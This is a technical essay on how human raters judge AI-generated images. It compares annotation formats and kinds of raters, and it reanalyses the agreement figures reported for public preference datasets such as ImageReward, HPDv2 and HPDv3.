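If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the last word is misspelled, the score is 2/3. If there is also an extra word between two of the words, the score falls to 1/3. With a yes-or-no question, annotators must each decide for themselves whether a near miss counts as correct.

There is good evidence that word-by-word marking works better than the yes-or-no question, because their intervals don't overlap. The evidence that it works better than the 1-to-5 score is weaker, because those intervals do overlap, although extreme disagreement fell sharply. Reference images clearly helped annotators answer, but all three intervals in that test overlap, so the study doesn't establish that they also improved agreement. References may also narrow what annotators accept as correct. For example, an annotator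 with three daytime photographs of a landmark might mark down a correct picture of it at night.

The small panel limits all these results. The researchers report that agreement under the new methods stabilizes with about four annotators, based on smaller groups drawn from the same six people. Any two groups of four from a panel of six share at least two members, so some stability is guaranteed. Resampling the same six people also cannot show how crowdworkers or artists would have answered. Each person used every format, so familiarity may have helped the formats they used later.

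A larger study, *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), supports part of the conclusion. It collected about 108,000 judgments of how well images from four generators matched 2,000 prompts. On the half of the prompts written to test particular skills, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.56 to 0.59 for a 1-to-5 score, 0.67 to 0.72 for word-by-word judgments, and 0.70 to 0.75 for a series of yes-or-no questions. On the other half, taken from existing collections, raters sometimes agreed more on the 1-to-5 score.

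The form of the question also changed which generator came last on those existing prompts. Imagen came last with the 1-to-5 score, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did with the yes-or-no questions. Not all of these differences in averages were statistically significant.

Specific questions can also be wrong. For a prompt that specified no cars, one of the software-generated yes-or-no questions was whether the image contained cars. Images that scored close to 1 out of 1 in the other formats scored 0.5 to 0.67 in the yes-or-no format. Annotators could all answer such a question the same way and still give the image the wrong score.

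### Marked area is a poor measure of harm

Alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.82 in the skill-aligned study, but the brush measures something different from the score. The researchers divide the number of marked pixels by the total in the image. In a portrait 1,024 pixels square, an extra finger 20 pixels wide and 80 long covers 0.15% of the image, while a patch of odd texture on the wall might cover 10%. Measured by area, the patch is about 65 times worse than the finger, though most people would mind the finger more.

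Measuring disagreement by area also makes it look small. If one annotator marks the whole six-fingered hand and another marks nothing, their answers differ by about 2% of the image. Disagreement counts as extreme only when the difference reaches 40%, so a 0% rate of extreme disagreement was almost guaranteed.

Alpha can mislead in the same way. Suppose two annotators mark flaws in ten images. On nine of them, one annotator marks 1% of the image and the other marks nothing, and they alternate roles from image to image. On the tenth, where much of the background has melted, they mark 30% and 28%. They disagree about whether there is any flaw in each of the first nine images, but alpha is 0.99 if it uses squared differences, as it usually does for measurements. The one large patch makes the disagreement expected by chance so large that the small differences barely affect alpha. A few heavily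 marked images could also explain why the brush's interval extends down to 0.56, since agreement would drop in any resample that left them out.

The researchers later used the brush in a full evaluation of four generators on 43 prompts. All four scored between 0.995 and 0.998 for artifacts, where 1 means nobody marked anything. The researchers conclude that recent generators have largely closed the gap in suppressing artifacts. But a generator would also average 0.997 if one portrait in six had an entirely malformed hand and the others were perfect.

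The brush is still useful for showing where annotators see a fault, and its heatmaps show strong agreement on clear defects. But a team has to ask annotators how much a fault matters. Annotators could mark the hand first and then say how much it spoils the picture for its intended use, much as the RichHF-18K annotators marked faults before scoring plausibility. Teams still need to test whether marking first makes the later score more consistent.

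### When one verdict is enough

If a team wants to know which picture people would choose, the overall question is the right one, because a list of specific qualities may leave out something that matters to them. The question should state the purpose, as in "Which would you use as your phone wallpaper?", so that raters have a shared basis for weighing visual polish against a flaw such as a badly drawn hand. If they are asked only "Which is better?", each may have a different use in mind.

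Asking for an overall verdict can also work better when the budget is limited. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how well it satisfied them for a particular use. One reward model learned directly from the average rating. Others first predicted answers to as many as twelve specific questions, such as whether the image was distorted, then combined those answers into one score. The direct model predicted new ratings better and needed fewer labels.

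However, an AI model supplied the specific answers in this experiment, so its mistakes may have made those reward models worse. Combining the twelve answers also leaves out anything the questions don't cover. In a controlled test where the researchers knew which qualities determined the preference, specific feedback did help.

### Recombining separate answers

A team that collects separate answers can still produce a single score. In VisionReward, each "yes" adds a fixed weight to the image's total:

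$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To find the weights, Xu and colleagues took pairs of images with a known overall preference and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the differences in their answers. Prediction accuracy rose from 77.6% with 200 pairs to 81.3% with 4,000, then stopped improving. A few thousand overall verdicts are therefore enough to set the weights for a much larger set of specific answers.

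Suppose that, under the published weights, the glossy portrait scores 0.076 for bright colours, 0.051 for being very clear and 0.211 for not being monotonous. The plain one scores 0.072 for perfect hands and 0.082 for a completely correct body. If all the other answers are the same, the glossy portrait leads by 0.184, which gives it a 55% chance of winning. Unlike a rater's private verdict, this calculation shows which answers outweighed the one about hands.

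The weights need careful reading, though. Two of the questions about hands have a weight of zero, in part because the vision-language model that supplies the answers did badly on them. It was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were "essentially correct". Matching the prompt has the largest weight, at 2.354, compared with 0.583 for the next largest. But its correlation with preference is only 0.297, barely above the 0.288 for not looking fragmented. Questions with overlapping content share their weight, while prompt match has only one question and so keeps all of its weight.

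Another method selects training pairs without weights. Xu and colleagues kept a pair only if one image scored at least as high as the other on every broad dimension. This rule would exclude the pair of glossy and plain portraits, because one leads on visual quality and the other on fidelity, so the generator would never learn to accept worse hands for a glossier image. In their image experiment, about 760,000 of 1.77 million possible pairs passed.

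In a test on videos, ordinary selection lowered the generator's score for prompt match from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. VisionReward was used both to select and to score, so this test can't show whether people would notice the difference.

Discarding pairs also discards information about which qualities people prefer when they can't have them all. A team that needs this information can keep the separate answers and fit a different set of weights for each use. For example, it could collect a few thousand overall verdicts from people choosing phone wallpapers and a few thousand more from people choosing posters, without having anyone grade the hands in the images again.

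## Choosing the raters: users, crowdworkers, trained annotators or artists

A rater's background can change a label by affecting which flaws they notice and which images they like. An artist may notice a sixth finger that a crowdworker misses, and may also dislike glossy portraits even when the hands are right. Noticing more flaws is clearly useful, but an artist's taste is useful only if the team wants the generator to learn it.

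### Four kinds of rater

Users who judge images made from their own prompts know what they had in mind. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 331,955 images from users of the generator Midjourney, who had each picked a favourite from four images. Outsiders find such choices hard to predict. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed ten experts some images that a user had liked or disliked, then asked which of two new images the user preferred. The experts were right only 57.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The drawback of using such data is that researchers don't control what users type. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices made by users of a web application, Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts accounted for 34.9% of the records.

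An anonymous crowd judges images made from other people's prompts. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes a vote run by Rapidata, which distributes short tasks through mobile apps. More than 144,000 people in 145 countries cast over 2 million votes on images from four generators, with 26 votes per pair on each question. Each person cast about 15 votes, so no one person's taste had much effect on the results. A session of up to three choices took 12.5 seconds on average. Anyone who answered too fast had to wait five seconds, and test questions with obvious answers caught people who weren't paying attention. But people who view images on a phone for only a few seconds are unlikely to notice small defects.

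Trained contractors rate images as a job, following written guidelines. For Human Preference Dataset v2, Wu and colleagues assembled 50 labelers and 7 checkers. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images, and their first choices were compared with the checkers' top two. There was no fixed pass mark, and candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. About 61% of all candidates were hired.

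Professionals are people who make or assess images for a living, such as the fine-arts specialists who judged the PPAINT paintings.

The word "expert" in a dataset's description doesn't reliably indicate what kind of rater it used. Wu and colleagues write that their annotators are average people with no special training in art, not experts, but their table comparing datasets labels them "Expert", along with ImageReward's annotators. They probably use the word there to distinguish paid contractors from web users. Ma and colleagues refer to "specialist annotators", but the supplement to *HPSv3* describes a mix of college students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers.

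### Ten designers and nine criteria

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience. The designers judged posters, flyers, logos, presentations and similar work from four generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. Five designers judged aesthetics, using briefs that described each design's purpose and style. The other five mostly judged whether each design followed its brief, which described its purpose and contents. The study used nine criteria, each with its own set of 80 prompts.

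The designers read the prompt on a separate screen, then compared the four designs two at a time without knowing which generator had made them. They could zoom in and had no time limit, but they had to choose left or right. The reported hours work out to about 24 seconds per comparison, including reading the prompt. At roughly $90 an hour, each comparison cost about 60 cents. Software turned the six choices for each prompt into a ranking.

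The table shows how closely any two designers' rankings matched on average (Kendall's tau). The last column shows how often HPSv2.1, an updated version of the reward model trained on Human Preference Dataset v2, agreed with the majority of the five designers.

| Criterion | Tau between designers | HPSv2.1's match with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (style briefs) | 0.159 | 56.1% |
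| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 59.0% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 48.7% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 57.1% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 50.4% |
| Overall preference (content briefs) | 0.163 | 57.7% |
| Colour accuracy | 0.144 | 54.2% |
| Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 52.3% |
| Text accuracy | 0.224 | 53.1% |

A tau of 0.103 means that two designers ordered about 55% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.224 means about 61%. Zhu and colleagues show that this is more agreement than random rankings would produce, but it is still low for professionals. Text accuracy understandably had the highest agreement, because spelling has a right answer, unlike colour harmony. Designers agreed surprisingly little even on text, perhaps partly because they couldn't record a tie. If all four generators spelled every word correctly, the designers still had to rank them, and would have done so almost arbitrarily.

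The designers didn't agree much about errors either. For the two overall criteria, they also marked each image as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning content that departed from the prompt. Krippendorff's alpha for these marks was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as having major hallucinations, so professional experience evidently didn't give them a common threshold for a serious error.

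### How far the reward model is from the designers

HPSv2.1 agreed with the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs on average, the best result among the nine existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested. They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer, but that ceiling is inflated because their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. By the same formula, five people choosing at random would score 69%.

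The vote counts allow a fairer comparison of each designer with the other four. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 5–0 split, every designer matches the others. In a 4–1 split, four of the five do. In a 3–2 split, the two in the minority are outvoted, and each of the three in the majority finds the other four tied, which counts as half a match. The average is

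$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.60.$$

A designer therefore predicts the other designers' preferences about 60% of the time, and the reward model's 54.3% is a little under halfway from chance to that level. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' labels learned to predict their preferences with 61.1% accuracy.

Leaving aside the two overall preferences, HPSv2.1 did best on mood and colour harmony, and did no better than chance on visual hierarchy and typographic craft. These results are consistent with a bias towards surface qualities. However, each figure comes from 480 pairs and has a standard error of at least 2.3 percentage points, so only the largest differences are reliable. The model also learned mostly from photographs and illustrations, where typography rarely matters. The contractors who labelled those images might have judged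 typography well if they had been shown posters.

### Why the panels can't be compared directly

Zhu and colleagues also reanalysed the test set of Human Preference Dataset v2, in which ten contractors ranked the same images. To match their own design, they kept the four strongest of the nine generators and repeatedly drew five contractors at random. The average tau was 0.302, so two contractors ordered about 65% of pairs the same way on average. The same method gave a tau of 0.216 for people ranking films and 0.144 for people ranking sushi. Designers judging graphic design therefore agreed about as much as people ranking films or sushi, and less than the contractors ranking generated images.

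The two panels judged different kinds of images from different generators, which alone could explain why the designers agreed with each other less often than the contractors did. The gap therefore doesn't establish that professionals have more individual tastes than ordinary people. Wu and colleagues report agreement for every pair of generators in their test set, with the same annotators and guidelines throughout. Agreement was 61.6% when the images came from two early generators, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE. Changing only the generators moved agreement by more than 31 percentage points, while the gap between the designers and the contractors is about 7 points. The four generators in TASTE date from December 2025 to February 2026 and may have been closer to each other in quality.

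The protocols also differed. The contractors had guidelines on whether appeal or prompt match should take priority, which would make their answers more similar, and they gave one overall ranking instead of judging separate criteria. A clean test would show both groups the same images with the same question, screen and time limit.

### What designers disagree about

Disagreement among professionals can also reflect stable differences in taste. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which were coded by the language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The designers chose one screen in each pair and said whether it was better or much better. Percent agreement on the winner was 62.4%, and alpha was 0.25.

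Alpha fell to 0.10 when the calculation also included the strength of the preference. One designer used the milder answer 6% of the time and another 99.5%, so "much better" meant something different to each of them. Agreement also depended on the type of screen. It was 72% for forms, where a clear layout is easy to recognise, but between 54% and 57% for login pages, media players, camera screens and terms of service.

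Thirteen of the designers later wrote reasons for their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the reasons into themes, so the categories are approximate. Some designers wanted calm screens with few options, and others wanted more information in view. Some found light backgrounds trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked premium. They also disagreed about decorative images and about whether a screen should emphasize one main action, and none of these disagreements arose because someone had missed a defect.

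Peng and colleagues then trained models to predict the designers' choices. A model trained on one designer's 360 pairs predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on all 7,200 of the group's pairs. Each designer must therefore have had fairly consistent preferences, which pooling the data hid. If the disagreement had been random error, the model trained on more pairs should have predicted better, because the errors would have averaged out.

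Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that their own designers shared one weak order of preference, blurred by noise, and did not form camps. Their evidence is that majority votes formed loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) for 6–15% of prompts, compared with 21% for random rankings. This is good evidence against random ranking, but it does not rule out two opposed camps. If three designers rank four images one way and two rank them in the reverse order, the majority vote follows the three and contains no loop.

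Professional experience can make a rater more tolerant of defects. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes instructing raters to ignore placeholder text and unloaded images, and to treat flawed screens as starting points they would need to fix. Given the same instructions, a designer who can repaint a hand in five minutes might choose the glossy portrait because its lighting would be harder to add to the plain one.

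### Using artists to select other raters

Artists are expensive, so a team might have them judge a small set of images and hire people who agree with them. Ma and colleagues did this for most of their dataset, HPDv3. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, with 80% agreement. To join the project, annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set.

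If a candidate matches the artists' answers with probability $p$ on each pair, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}.$$

The last column shows what would happen if candidates could take the test up to three times with fresh pairs.

| Candidate's match with the artists | Passes at the first attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
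| 80% | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The test is very good at keeping out people who click at random, but less good at separating people whose choices closely match the artists' from those whose choices match loosely. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 would match the artists 80% of the time and 900 would match them 65% of the time. About 63 of the first group and 106 of the second would pass, so most of those hired would be from the weaker group. A longer test with the same 80% pass mark would reject more of the weaker group, but would still reject many of the stronger group. The test also rejects some artists. If 80% convergence means that a typical artist gives the agreed answer 80% of the time, 37% of typical artists would fail at the first attempt.

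Passing HPDv3's test shows that a candidate's choices resemble the artists' choices, but not why. The candidate may have spotted the same malformed hands or may simply like the same colours. The test also rejects observant people whose tastes differ from the artists', which probably explains some of HPDv3's high agreement. The contractors' test for Human Preference Dataset v2 was looser and let such people explain their choices. A team that mainly wants annotators who notice defects should test them on pairs where the defect is known and the images are otherwise alike.

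An entry test also can't ensure that annotators look carefully afterwards. The supplement to *HPSv3* gives two example pairs, on which annotators spent averages of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds. The fastest answer to one of them took less than a second.

### Do artists see more?

There is good evidence that artists notice things other people miss. For *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues asked three groups to tell human art from generated images in seven styles, including photography, cartoon and watercolour. Each person judged 20 images, and the researchers left out "not sure" answers.

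| Group | People | Accuracy | Human art mistaken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 177 | 59% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% |
| Artists experienced at spotting AI images | 13 | 83% | 21% |

The artists mentioned hands, hair, eyes and lines, and armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't. The most experienced group also used their knowledge of materials. In one supposed watercolour, they noticed white strokes over dark ones, which transparent paint can't produce.

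Training may not account for the whole gap. The professional artists were volunteers recruited on social media, many of whom probably cared strongly about the subject, while the crowdworkers were doing a paid task. Ha and colleagues also report that the artists took longer over each image, and longer viewing helps ordinary people too. The gap also varied by generator. Artists recognised 84% of images from Stable Diffusion XL and crowdworkers 68%, but for Midjourney v6 the figures were 62% and 50%. These generators were current in early 2024, and the artists' advantage may differ on newer ones.

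Such a gap could change preference labels even if all three groups had the same taste. Suppose again that people who notice nothing guess. Then 18% of crowdworkers, 51% of professional artists and 66% of the experienced group noticed something. If the same shares noticed the extra finger, and if in every group 70% of raters who saw it and 10% of the others chose the plain portrait, that portrait would get 21% of the crowdworkers' votes, 40% of the artists' and 50% of the experienced group's.

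However, the experienced artists mistook about a fifth of the human art for AI, often because they had found a real mistake by the artist. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place. A rater this observant might reject a picture for a flaw that almost nobody else would see or mind. The artists also described AI images as looking "too clean, rendered, and detailed", a description that nearly fits the glossy portrait, so they might mark it down for looking like AI even if its hands were perfect.

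One experiment found no difference between artists and laypeople in choosing between images, but it was a weak test. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople wrote prompts to copy a reference image or to depart from it as far as possible. After each prompt, they had 30 seconds to pick the most suitable of four results. The researchers scored each pick with an automatic measure of similarity. Artists wrote slightly better prompts, but the groups did not differ significantly at picking (p = 0.71).

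The four results were usually nearly alike, with an average similarity of at least 0.91 (1 means identical), so trained raters had few differences to notice. The task was also to judge resemblance, not which picture was better. Hiring artists to choose among near-duplicates may therefore be a waste of money, but the result doesn't show whether artists would choose differently from non-artists between a glossy portrait with a bad hand and a plain one with a good hand.

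### Do crowds rely on surface cues?

Mo and colleagues write that crowd participants are more likely than experts to rely on salient surface cues, such as colour palettes and style patterns, and often judge on first impressions. This remark looks like a finding because their paper describes two panels.

Two panels tested a new image generator that adapts to a user's taste. Raters saw images that a user had liked, then chose which of two new images from different systems better suited that user. The 15 raters with visual design experience preferred the new generator to each competing system in more than 63% of comparisons. The 50 crowdworkers made 900 comparisons and preferred it in 79% to 97%, depending on the competing system.

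The crowdworkers' wider margins fit the idea that they relied on colour and style, but don't establish it. Mo and colleagues report no response times for either panel and no test that changed only the colours. Attention to colour and style was also part of the task, since experts were told to judge whether the palette and artistic style matched the user's liked images. Experts may have produced narrower margins because they gave more weight to the prompt, or because they saw faults in both pictures. The idea is still a reasonable hypothesis, and a team could test it by giving both groups the same pairs with the saturation of one image turned up.

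### When ordinary taste is the right target

Mo and colleagues add that the crowd's habits make it a more realistic proxy for general users. This is the best argument for lay raters. A generator that will make phone wallpapers and birthday cards for the public should learn the public's preferences, including a liking for warm light and smooth skin that artists may find vulgar. The supplement to *HPSv3* likewise presents its young and varied annotators as a way to capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Replacing them with artists would make the labels more professional but possibly less accurate for that purpose.

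Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen also argue for a broad pool of raters, because small panels often come with little information about who the raters are, which makes their biases hard to detect. The distribution of Rapidata voters across continents roughly matched that of the world's population, though Africa was over-represented and Asia slightly under-represented. Young people were also over-represented. A global sample would poorly represent the customers of a product sold only in Japan, so a team needs to know its audience before it can correct such imbalances by recruiting or weighting.

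The same vote suggests that lay raters can give more than a first impression if asked. In one question, people chose the image they preferred without seeing the prompt. In another, they chose the image that was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things. Stable Diffusion 3 came last of the four generators on preference but second on plausibility, while DALL·E 3 came second on preference and last on plausibility. The differences were small, and an error had left some of Stable Diffusion's images bland or senseless, which could have affected both results. Still, adding a question about defects costs far less than replacing the crowd with designers.

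Lay taste is a weaker justification when raters didn't see the flaw. Someone who picks the six-fingered portrait in four seconds may regret it after a week of looking at it on their phone. Their vote records what they liked at the time, but a careful team wants to know what they would still like after noticing the hand. Professionals' own dislike of the hand can't settle that, because the work on highlighted artifacts showed that ordinary people often don't mind, or don't recognise, a flaw that trained annotators have marked.

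Artists or trained annotators could search a sample of images for defects, while lay raters from the intended audience choose between the images before and after seeing those defects. If many of the choices change, the team should try a better display or more viewing time before looking for different raters. Where the customers are professionals, as with software for making posters and logos, designers should also choose between the images. There should be more than five designers, because in each of the two TASTE groups a single designer was involved in most of the widest disagreements.

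Whoever the raters are, each label should carry an anonymous code for the person who gave it. Peng and colleagues could separate individual taste from noise only because they kept these codes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the public release of ImageReward doesn't include them, so nobody outside the project can check whether its annotators disagreed at random or in consistent ways.

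## Reading the agreement figures of public preference datasets

A team checking whether its raters agree well enough will usually look for a published figure to compare with. The table lists the figures that Xu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues report for their datasets, along with one for the web users' choices in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues report no agreement figure for MHP. HPDv2 stands for Human Preference Dataset v2.

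| Dataset | Year | Who judged | Judges per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | Trained annotators | Not given | Percent agreement between two annotators | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | 2023 | The researchers | Not given | Percent agreement between two researchers | 71.2% |
| ImageReward | 2023 | Trained annotators | Not given | One annotator against the annotators' majority | 53.9% |
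| HPDv2 | 2023 | Trained contractors | 10 in the test set, 1 in training | Percent agreement between two contractors | 78.1% |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | Trained contractors | 10 in the test set | One contractor against the average ranking | 85.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 | The researchers' friends and colleagues | 1 user, whose choice they guessed | Points for guessing the user's choice | 68.0% |
| RichHF-18K | 2023 | Annotators | 3 | All three scores identical | About 25% |
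| RichHF-18K | 2023 | Annotators | 3 | All three scores within one point | About 85% |
| MHP | 2024 | Crowdsourced annotators | 3 | None | None |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | Annotators who passed a test set by artists | 9 to 19 | "Convergence" | 76.5% |

Ranking the datasets by these values would be a mistake, because the values count different things and describe pairs of very different difficulty.

### What each percentage counts

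Xu and colleagues measured agreement for ImageReward on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. They report 65.3% agreement among annotators, with a margin of 5.6 points, and 71.2% among themselves, with a margin of 11.1 points, so the data hardly establish that researchers agree more than annotators. They don't say how they counted ties. Their ranking screen has five slots that hold two images each, so a prompt with nine images must produce at least four tied pairs. Dropping tied pairs would raise agreement, since tied images tend to be close in quality.

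The 68.0% for Pick-a-Pic comes from a guessing task. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they call expert annotators, to judge 500 test pairs, each from a different user, and compared their answers with the users' choices. An answer earned one point if it matched the user's label, half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie, and no points otherwise.

Under this rule, a random classifier scored 56.8%. Always answering "tie" would earn half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every tie, so it would also score 56.8% if 13.6% of the users' labels were ties. The human guessers closed 26% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. With a baseline of 50%, ImageReward's annotators closed 31% of the gap and HPDv2's contractors 56%. Pick-a-Pic's 68.0% therefore represents less agreement than ImageReward's 65.3%.

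The guessers also had a harder job because they saw only the prompt, not what the user had in mind. A user who imagined the woman with the tea as elderly might reject a glossy portrait of a young one, and a guesser could not know the reason from the prompt.

Liang and colleagues measured agreement in RichHF-18K by the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores on a five-point scale. The dataset had 27 annotators in all, according to *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later paper that uses it. Whether 85% within one point is impressive depends on how the annotators used the scale. If they had ignored the images and given a 3 half the time, a 2 or a 4 a fifth of the time each, and a 1 or a 5 a twentieth of the time each, all three scores would be identical for 14% of images and within one point for 58%. The real figures are clearly better, but by much less than a reader might assume from the 85%.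 A one-point difference can also decide a preference. If one annotator gives two portraits 3 and 4 and another gives them 4 and 3, their scores are within a point on both portraits, but they prefer different ones.

HPDv3's "convergence" is the hardest figure to interpret, because Ma and colleagues give no formula for it and say only that it assesses agreement among annotators who judge pairs with the same prompt. They report a convergence of 59.9% for HPDv2, while Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for the same dataset. Convergence may be corrected for chance, since correcting 78.1% for chance gives 56%, but this is a guess. Only the two convergence figures can be compared with each other, and HPDv3's 76.5% is well above HPDv2's 59.9%. Comparing HPDv3's 76.5% with HPDv2's 78.1% would instead suggest that agreement was slightly lower in HPDv3.

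Model accuracy on HPDv3 also can't be compared with the convergence of its annotators, because the two measures are on different scales. The reward model HPSv3 predicts 76.9% of the preferences in HPDv3's test set, and the annotators' convergence is 76.5%, but the similarity of these figures is meaningless.

### Easy pairs raise agreement

In HPDv2's test set, agreement ranges from 61.6% to 93.1% depending on which two image sources are compared. The sources are nine generators and, for some prompts, a real photograph, which makes 45 possible pairings. Agreement averages 77.9% across these pairings, so the published 78.1% is essentially an average over this particular mix.

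Five of the nine generators, including GLIDE and VQGAN+CLIP, appear only in the test set, and most of them lose clearly to the other four (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, CogView2 and DALL·E 2). In comparisons among only these four, average agreement is 65.1%, almost exactly the figure for ImageReward. The two projects used different prompts and images, so the match is partly luck. Still, the 13-point gap between the published figures is probably due more to the weak generators in HPDv2's test set than to the quality of its contractors.

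The lower figure is also a better guide to agreement on HPDv2's training labels, which compare these four generators with each other and with photographs. Nobody can measure that agreement directly, because a single contractor ranked each group.

HPDv3 has an even wider mix of images, so many of its comparisons must be easy. It includes images from GLIDE, early versions of Stable Diffusion and much newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, along with real photographs that scored in the top tenth of their category on an automatic measure of beauty.

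Ma and colleagues also filtered their pairs. They describe a 90% agreement threshold, and for training they kept only pairs with a confidence above 95%. These percentages are apparently not raw vote shares, since in one of their examples eight of nine annotators (89%) agreed and the confidence is 0.98. They don't say whether the 76.5% describes the pairs before or after filtering, and the difference could be large.

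Suppose ten annotators judge every pair. On half of the pairs, 95% of people would prefer the same image, and on the other half only 60% would. Two annotators then agree on 71% of pairs. If the team keeps only the pairs where at least nine of the ten votes went to one image, it keeps about 91% of the clear pairs and 5% of the close ones. This filtering raises agreement to 93% on the remaining pairs without changing any annotator's answers.

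Filtering like this can be sensible for training, because labels on close pairs are mostly noise. But it also removes pairs that raters disagree on for a good reason. For example, when a glossy portrait with six fingers on one hand is compared with a plain one with five, some raters may notice the extra finger and others may not. The pair would probably be filtered out, so the reward model would not be trained on it.

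### From agreement to the share who choose the favourite

An agreement of 65.3% sounds barely better than tossing a coin, but it is compatible with a fairly strong shared preference. Suppose that every pair has a favourite and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other image, so

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

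| Percent agreement | Where it comes from | Implied share choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 61.6% | HPDv2, FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP | 74% |
| 65.3% | ImageReward, two annotators | 78% |
| 71.2% | ImageReward, two researchers | 83% |
| 78.1% | HPDv2, two contractors | 87% |
| 93.1% | HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE | 96% |

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is plainly false for HPDv2. When difficulty varies, the true average share of raters who choose the favourite is lower than the formula gives. It is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. In that case, 65.3% agreement would mean unanimity on 31% of pairs and an even split on 69%, and the average share would also be 65.3%. The average share is therefore between 65% and 78% for ImageReward, and between 78% and 87% for HPDv2.

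HPDv2 offers a rough check, because Wu and colleagues also compared single contractors with the average ranking and found a match of 85.0%. This is slightly below the top of the range, as expected if some pairs are harder than others. Converting the agreement for each of the 45 pairings separately and then averaging gives 86.8%, which accounts for part of the shortfall. The rest may come from differences between prompts.

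The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. If 78% of raters always preferred glossy images and 22% always preferred plain ones, two raters picked at random would agree as often as two raters who share one taste but each mistakenly choose against it 22% of the time.

### ImageReward's puzzling 53.9%

According to Xu and colleagues, an annotator agrees with another annotator on 65.3% of pairs but with the majority of annotators on only 53.9%. On an ordinary reading, this should be impossible, because agreement with the majority must be at least as high as agreement between individuals. If a share $q$ of the annotators, at least half, prefers one image in a pair, then the average annotator matches the majority with probability $q$. Two annotators match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is never more than $q$ when $q$ is at least one half. The 53.9% figure is even stranger because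 the researchers matched the same majority on 73.4% of pairs.

One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues left each annotator's own vote out of the majority and counted ties among the others as misses. Suppose that five annotators are unanimous on 42% of pairs and split three to two on the rest, so that any two of them agree on 65%. On a split pair, the other four annotators tie if the one left out was on the larger side, and vote three to one against that annotator otherwise. Both count as misses, so each annotator matches the others only on the unanimous 42%. A different mix of votes could give 53.9%. The researchers would score higher because they would be compared with all five annotators, who can't tie. However, Xu and colleagues don't give the panel size or the rule for ties, and the table may simply contain a mistake.

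Wu and colleagues repeat both ImageReward figures without comment. Their table lists ImageReward's 53.9% next to 85.0% as the match between one person and the average, which makes ImageReward's annotators look almost random. 65.3% is the figure to use until someone explains the 53.9%.

### How a reward model can beat a person

Several papers report that a reward model predicts people's choices better than other people do. That sounds odd, since the model learned everything it knows about preference from people, but it follows from the arithmetic above. If a model picks the favourite in a share $m$ of pairs, it matches a randomly chosen rater with probability

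$$mp + (1-m)(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 0.78, a single person has $m = 0.78$ and matches another rater 65% of the time. A model that picks the favourite in 90% of pairs matches that rater 72% of the time, and one that always picks it reaches 78%. A model can therefore exceed the agreement between two people if it identifies the popular choice more reliably than one person does. Training on many people's labels can achieve this by averaging out individual slips and tastes. The ceiling for a reward model is therefore the share of raters who choose the favourite, rather than the agreement between two people.

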